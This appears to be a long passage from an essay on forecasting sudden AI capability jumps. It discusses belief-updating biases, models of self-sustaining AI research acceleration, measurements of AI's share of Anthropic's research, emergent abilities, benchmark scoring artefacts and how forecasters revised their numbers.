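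In a 2005 study by Cade Massey and George Wu, participants watched a series of coloured balls and judged whether the process producing them had switched to a different one. They overreacted most when switches were rare and the evidence was noisy, and under-reacted most when switches were common and the evidence was clear. They focused on the latest ball and paid too little attention to the kind of process that produced it. A technology with a long steady trend and many doubtful announcements resembles the situation with rare switches and noisy evidence, so scepticism about each announcement is reasonable, but a clean full-size test warrants less scepticism.

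With a likelihood ratio of 20, a forecaster at 10 per cent should move straight to 69 per cent. If she limited herself to steps of 11 points, she would need six of them, and until the last she would be giving forecasts she knew were too low. In a quiet year she should move very little. If a 10 per cent chance of a jump is spread evenly over ten years, a year without one lowers the chance of a jump by the original deadline to about 9 per cent. A good forecasting record for a rare jump may therefore show many small falls and one large rise.

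### A procedure for catching the errors

Forecasters do better to write the conditional forecast before the result arrives. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff described real experiments to people and asked how likely a repeat was to give the same result. People who had learned the first result gave higher probabilities than people who had only been asked to suppose it. A forecast written in advance avoids this effect. It also limits under-reaction, because a forecaster who has committed to moving from 10 to 69 per cent will notice if she stops at 46.

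Listing what would stop the mechanism, in as much detail as the routes by which it would succeed, can help correct overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier studies in which people were wrong about 20 per cent of the time when they said they were certain, and would bet money on those answers. In their own experiments, writing down reasons against a chosen answer made people's confidence more accurate, while writing reasons for it did not. Three or four serious obstacles are enough, and trying to list many more can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people asked for ten ways an event might have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, because they struggled to think of ten.

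Forecasters can also state the forecast they would make if the test failed. The coherence test described earlier needs this figure, and it also exposes double standards. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people with firm views on the death penalty two conflicting studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be unbiased did not help, but it did help to tell them to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. The advice to consider the opposite is old, and Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) count Francis Bacon among its advocates.

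Forecasters can catch errors in their memory of earlier estimates by keeping a dated record of them. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, people estimated the probabilities of various outcomes. Psychologists later asked them to recall those estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, people generally remembered higher probabilities than they had given. Without a written record, a forecaster can similarly come to believe that she expected a capability jump all along.

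For the new bicycle battery, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Written on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Question | Will shops sell an electric bicycle with a 200 km range within five years? |
| Forecast today | 6% |
| Chance that the June test succeeds | 27% |
| Forecast if it succeeds | 17% |
| Forecast if it fails | 2% |
| What would stop it | Overheating in a full pack; rapid wear; no money for a factory |
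| What counts as success | An independent laboratory measures twice the usual charge |

Suppose the test succeeds and, after a week of excited coverage, the forecaster feels that the probability is 40 per cent. She should check whether she learned anything in June that her March forecast did not allow for. If the laboratory also ran a full-size pack through a thousand charges without overheating, that removes one of her obstacles and justifies going above 17 per cent. If she can only picture the bicycles more clearly, she should write down 17. If she feels that 8 per cent is about right, she needs an equally specific reason for staying below 17. If the five years pass without such a bicycle in the shops, she should score the forecast as written, even if a manufacturer has promised one for the following spring.

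## Which mechanisms for sudden AI jumps have been shown, and to what stage

AI systems already speed up the research that produces better AI systems, at least at one company. Nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself, as an intelligence explosion would require. New training methods and thresholds in training, where a model abruptly gains a skill, have a longer record as possible causes of sudden jumps. The table gives the furthest stage each mechanism had reached by November 2026.

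| Mechanism | Furthest stage | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems assisting AI researchers | In use | Progress at Anthropic roughly twice as fast as before |
| AI research that accelerates without more people or chips | On paper | None observed |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | In use since 2024 | A steeper trend |
| Thresholds in training | In the laboratory, for single skills | Abrupt gains on some tests |

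### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Whether the feedback loop in AI research accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did the research and the number of computer chips stayed fixed. All progress would then come from software, meaning algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

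Progress accelerates in this case if each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles software performance. The number of performance doublings per doubling of effort is called *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling total effort makes the software four times as good, so the AI researchers work four times as fast. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but they finish it in half the time. If *r* is 0.5, they work only about 1.4 times as fast, so twice as much work takes them about 1.4 times as long.

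Suppose the first doubling of software performance takes twelve months:

| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

Eth and Davidson think that past research on AI algorithms is consistent with an *r* above 1. They also consider two bottlenecks that the table leaves out: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power. They expect researchers to find ways around both, partly because better algorithms have let training runs and experiments use less computing power in the past.

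In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far a software intelligence explosion might go. They quote Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that a million-fold software gain could turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts into 30 million, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. They call their model "extremely basic" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

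### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it stands, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives 1.
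2. The proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.
3. The response of the index to algorithmic efficiency. They use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, as in the table above, doubling software performance would double research effort. The last two quantities would then multiply to 1, and the condition would reduce to Eth and Davidson's, that *r* exceed 1.

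Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

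The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. With that figure the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate exceeds it. If the engineers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds. The calculation makes a self-sustaining loop look unlikely over the past two years, but it can't rule one out for the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

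The loop could also start and then stall. If the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, but some of that work has little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

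Better algorithms may also need more computing power to improve AI much. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is because of how algorithms work, and not just what researchers have chosen to study, a sudden improvement in algorithms would have a limited effect until companies had the chips to use it.

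*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a further test. A system has to help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources, and these gains have to continue from one system to the next. One fast year can't meet this test, because progress might speed up once and then settle at the new rate.

### What AI systems contribute to AI research

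Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

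Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

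Claude can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If it did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else continued at the old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it doubled the speed of the 90 per cent on which it at least collaborates, research would go 1.8 times as fast, because people would still do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

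Estimates of the actual effect differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, judging themselves |
| Growth in model capabilities since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

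Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the code figure that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions.

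METR's estimate of the growth in capabilities is the best of the three because it is based on measurements of the models themselves. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 given earlier covers only the growth of Anthropic's scores. Infobae reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true rate of improvement on well-specified tasks. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty. On the central estimates, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress that Anthropic made in a year.

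METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It acknowledges that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Its researchers saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. They have little confidence in that conclusion, and they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

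The speed-up is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Anthropic is still adding people and chips, so AI assistance can raise the rate of progress even if the loop would fade without those additions. The calculation also predates METR's report and doesn't include the unreleased models that METR examined.

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up have been lower than METR's. Its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Anthropic did not report a sustained doubling at that time. Its document for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 times, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Cotra thinks, after reading METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

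KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration of its AI development, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate its progress. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report from Anthropic within weeks that would cover where the company stands against its own policy.

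Tests of AI systems working on their own have had weaker results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, but the results fit METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of replacing them.

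METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that a 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It gave each model a highly optimised program and up to $10,000 to spend, and the models made only small further gains.

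*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on AI R&D to a robot helping to pick apples. Several researchers have observed that AI agents find only the easy improvements. If so, a new agent could quickly make many improvements and then stall until a more capable agent could make the harder ones. A paper of 28 September 2026 by more than twenty researchers tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Automating such projects would be a much stronger demonstration than anything so far.

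### Reasoning models and the change of slope

Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model writes out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and developers then adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024.

This mechanism has passed every stage, because millions of people use reasoning models. Its effect on Epoch AI's index was the small step and steeper slope described earlier. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the leading score rose about 90 per cent faster than before. At that pace, the score would take about a decade to get ten years ahead of the old trend.

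The cause is also uncertain, because April 2024 is five months before the release of o1. Either something else contributed, or the scores are too sparse to date the change precisely. The scores alone aren't enough to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of whatever else developers improved that year.

A similar change appears in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts its growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. On a logarithmic scale, the newer growth is 2.1 times as fast.

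The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Companies can quickly multiply the computing power they give it while that amount is small, but once it is large, it can't grow much faster than their total supply of chips. METR's study found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026. But the study and the post used different measures, and help from AI could have hidden a slowdown caused by the limited supply of chips.

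### Do abilities appear suddenly during training?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. If broad capabilities appeared in the same way, an ordinary increase in model size could produce a sudden jump without any new idea.

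Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method had created most of these surprises. A skill can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 70 per cent of the time gives a perfect answer only 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 35 per cent when accuracy per digit is 90 per cent, and to 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent.

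When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores rose smoothly. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave each answer either full credit or none. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a suitable rule.

This reply is good evidence that forecasters can often see an abrupt gain coming if they track a finer measure, but it doesn't show that the gain is unimportant. A sum with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to a bank, and a research project may fail if any of its steps fails. If a project has 100 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 97 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of finishing from about 5 to 90 per cent. An AI system could therefore become useful for long projects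 quite suddenly even if its reliability at each step had improved gradually.

Some abrupt changes also appear on smooth measures. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models acquire a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns during a short period early in training. The change shows up as a bump in the training loss, the basic measure of how well a model predicts text. But every finished model above a minimal size has already gone through this change, so it can't produce a jump between one released model and the next.

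In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered an explanation between the two positions. They trained many copies of the same small models, varying only the random starting conditions. On some tasks, a copy usually either learned the skill well or hardly learned it at all. The share of successful copies changed gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden leap from failure to success. Companies rarely train a very large model more than once, so they could see such leaps too.

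These experiments show thresholds for particular skills, most clearly in small models and on artificial tasks. None shows many unrelated skills crossing a threshold together, which a sudden jump on a broad measure would require.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, less than six months after the release.

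Epoch AI's broad index stayed close to its trend over a longer period that includes those months. The leading score rose 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14.

Both results can be correct. Designers of a new benchmark choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will go from failing nearly all of them to solving most within months. Developers may also work on the skills that a prominent new test requires. An index that combines many tests, some nearly solved and others barely begun, averages out much of these sudden gains.

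The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference came from the software, so it doesn't measure how fast models improve. AI Impacts' method can't convert the rise since March into years of progress either, because the benchmark had no earlier trend.

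Even on one index, the estimated speedup depends on where an analyst divides the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two ways to fit the scores of Anthropic's models up to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, the rate of progress nearly doubles, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

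Measuring the step in years avoids choosing between those slopes. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher, by a rough reading of a graph. At the earlier rate, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months, so the model was about four months early. Four months is a large step for a single release, but only about one-thirtieth of a ten-year jump.

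## How AI forecasters have revised their numbers

Many AI forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in late 2025, but few have published a probability of a sudden jump. One group that models how fast AI progress could accelerate now considers a very fast acceleration less likely, though it also moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

The most direct evidence of how far a demonstration would move such forecasts comes from a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers described several possible results and asked people what they would believe after each one.

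### Revisions stated in advance

METR and the institute questioned 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They mainly asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This would require effective compute to grow in some two-year period by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the computing power of an old one, using algorithms that need half as much power for the same performance. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take four times the original power, so effective compute has grown fourfold. As an invented example, tenfold growth every year from 2018 to 2024 would multiply effective compute by a million. The event would then require thousandfold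 growth in each of two years.

The question therefore describes a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. Six years of progress in two would put AI four years ahead of its old trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a jump. At that pace, AI would need five years to get ten years ahead. The deadline also leaves less time than it appears to, because the two-year period must begin by the start of 2027 to count.

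| Supposed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | No single figure; some were much more sceptical |

Both groups said they would learn little from an AI scoring above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected such a score by 2027. One participant also doubted that the benchmark tests original ideas or open-ended planning. If it doesn't, a high score would be weak evidence even if it came as a surprise.

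METR concludes that the month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, since the gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the superforecasters, as the experts' median rises by only half a point. The experts' median would pass 50 per cent, however, if a panel agreed that AI could replace researchers. The experts may have moved so little on the projects because they thought AI would probably complete them anyway, or because they thought an AI could do well on set projects and still be far from able to replace a research staff.

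The sample is too small to settle this. With ten people, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one or two participants can shift it noticeably. METR also saw signs that some participants understood the question differently from others.

The groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. When asked to suppose a threefold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the gap did not close.

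The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. Many superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Evidence that AI research is accelerating would therefore resolve little of the disagreement about those events.

### Checking whether the pilot's numbers fit together

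The coherence test described earlier limits how probable each supposed result can be. Take a superforecaster who gives the acceleration an 8 per cent chance now and 18 per cent if AI beats people on the month-long projects. Even if she thinks it can't happen without that result, the result can have at most this probability:

- 8 ÷ 18 ≈ 44 per cent

If she gives the acceleration a 5 per cent chance without the result, the figure falls to about 23 per cent. An expert with the median answers could choose any probability up to 98 per cent (20 ÷ 20.5). Agreement by the expert panel would raise that expert's estimate above 50 per cent, so he can give the panel at most a 40 per cent chance of agreeing.

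These limits assume that the medians behave like one person's answers, which they need not do. Three invented forecasters show the problem:

| | Forecast now | Forecast if AI succeeds at the projects | Highest coherent chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Second forecaster | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Median | 8% | 20% | 80% |

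Dividing the two median forecasts gives a limit of 40 per cent, which is not the limit for any of the three. The 44 per cent above therefore only roughly indicates what the superforecasters believed. A proper test must use each person's answers separately.

Neither of the two more informative results seems to have occurred by October 2026. AI agents tried to do the research in two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results, and people still took part in all of Anthropic's AI research. The pilot's forecasters therefore have no reason yet to adopt their conditional figures. If they expected a successful month-long project by now, they should have lowered their forecasts a little.

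### The same people, nine months apart

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and repeated the question in April and May 2026. Participants divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

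The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert could raise her average by 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points of probability from "as important as electricity" to "as important as agriculture". That is a substantial change of opinion in nine months, though it looks small on the scale. The superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed roughly half the gap between the groups.

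The averages also hide movement in both directions. About 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15 per cent rose by more than a level and 11 per cent fell by more than a level, so some participants drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months of AI news. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The average alone doesn't show whether experts disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

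AI could become as important as electricity by 2040 through fourteen years of steady progress, so a higher level on this scale doesn't mean a higher probability of a sudden jump.

The next survey in the series, in May and June 2026, asked for forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5 per cent if it was rapid. The figures for 2100 were 2 and 10 per cent. The institute could check these forecasts by asking the same people again in 2030, when the pace of progress should be clearer.

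### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The experts gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but one question is poor evidence that experts forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

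The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

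A reader of the article pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number of problems that AI could solve. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but each problem was worth almost 7 points, so the score exaggerates how quickly AI programming had improved.

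In a later forecast, from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast.

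Forecasters who underestimated test scores did not necessarily underestimate the probability of a jump. Epoch AI's broad index stayed close to its recent trend during this period, so they may have been wrong mainly about the speed of ordinary progress. They should extrapolate future scores more steeply, but they have a reason to raise the probability of a jump only if AI progress also moved well away from its earlier trend.

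These misses still matter for conditional forecasts, because the condition may be met years before forecasters expect. In its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute found that AI already had a capability that participants had not expected until later. A forecaster who has said what she would believe once AI reaches some level should check regularly whether it has reached that level.

### Individual forecasters who published their reasons

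Surveys seldom show which piece of evidence changed someone's mind, but several well-known AI forecasters have explained their own revisions in enough detail to check them.

Ajeya Cotra raised one forecast at least fourfold in a few weeks and left a related one unchanged. On 14 January 2026, she estimated that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, February 2026), she expected it to be more than 100 hours.

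In the meantime METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 for the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. Cotra also looked at the 19 tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours, it would reach about 68 hours by December, so her new figure implies somewhat faster growth. Her forecast may be impossible to score, because METR has too few long tasks to measure such a horizon.

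Cotra's other forecast was a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several forecasters had told her this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. She had learned that AI could do longer programming tasks, but full automation also requires judgment about which research to pursue, and AI was still worse than people at that. She therefore raised her estimate of the mechanism's strength without assuming that the other conditions would be met.

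Ryan Greenblatt made a larger revision to the probability of automation itself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raises his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to perhaps 26 per cent. That doubles the odds, so he treated all the new evidence together as having a likelihood ratio of about 2. He gives just under 30 per cent for a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

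That evidence included two large software projects that Greenblatt gave to AI agents, each of which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. They had clear tests to check their work against, so they could keep finding and correcting mistakes. On a difficult AI research task, the same system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

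Greenblatt also reports that he underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looks about 20 times as long. He raised his forecast partly because this success surprised him. But he thinks such tasks make up little of current AI research, which limits how much can be inferred from the success. Doubling the odds seems reasonable for a striking demonstration of one part of the mechanism. Greenblatt calls his numbers unstable, and in the week before publishing he had moved back towards later dates.

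Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Their largest published revision is in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved the expected date for AI that can fully automate coding 3 to 5 years later. The group made this change mostly because it had improved its forecasting model, and less because of new evidence about AI.

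With Lifland's estimates, the middle forecast moved back by about five years, which the group divides as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | about 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how fast AI's time horizon grows | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments also need computing power | about 1 year |

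The first change partly corrected an error in the old model and partly accounted for improvements becoming harder to find. Anyone who had moved their dates earlier because of the old model should also have moved them later again, even without new results from AI laboratories.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's first-quarter update reports that Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for automating a company's coding. He had thought AI would need to complete tasks that take a human three working years, with 80 per cent success, and he reduced this to one year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

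By August the group had added two other ways to estimate the date, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier arrival dates but a lower chance of a very rapid rise. The chance fell because the corrected model includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods agreed, though the group admits it may unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

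Kokotajlo had listed in December what would change his mind. Fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and twofold growth or less for later ones. He expected little evidence within a year about how fast AI would advance *after* automating its own research, because he thought that question depended mainly on how to build the model. His list gave the direction of each revision but not its size, so readers can use it to check only whether he moved his dates in the right direction.

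In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports moving his date for general AI about one year closer after weighing the year's evidence. He counts five developments that made him expect it sooner, including useful AI agents and the rapid growth of AI revenue. AI's continuing trouble with messy practical work made him expect it later. METR's time horizon had doubled every four months, as he had expected, so he did not revise his date because of it.

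Wiblin also partly reversed an earlier revision to his forecast after Redwood Research analysed AI's costs. In January he had thought that AI was improving largely by using more computing power on each answer, which would eventually make it too expensive. The later analysis found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3 per cent of the cost of a person doing the same METR tasks.

Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano as writing in March that a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon. Christiano thought so partly because "strong quantitative indicators" against it had disappeared. Cotra similarly wrote that she could no longer point to a trend that ruled out automated AI research in the near future. A forecaster who loses evidence against an event should return to roughly the probability she held before she had that evidence, and she should go higher only if she also has evidence for the event.

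### Comparing surveys from different years

AI Impacts has several times asked a new sample of AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better than people. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The twelve-year change after 2022 is large and followed the release of ChatGPT, but some of it could be because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's matched panel avoids this problem, but the people who keep answering may be unusually interested in AI, and repeating a question may remind them of their earlier answer.

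A revision's apparent size, and even its direction, can depend on whether the forecast is stated as a wait or a date. Hadshar reproduces a team's argument from the 2022 tournament that the AI Impacts forecast had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed in the meantime, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

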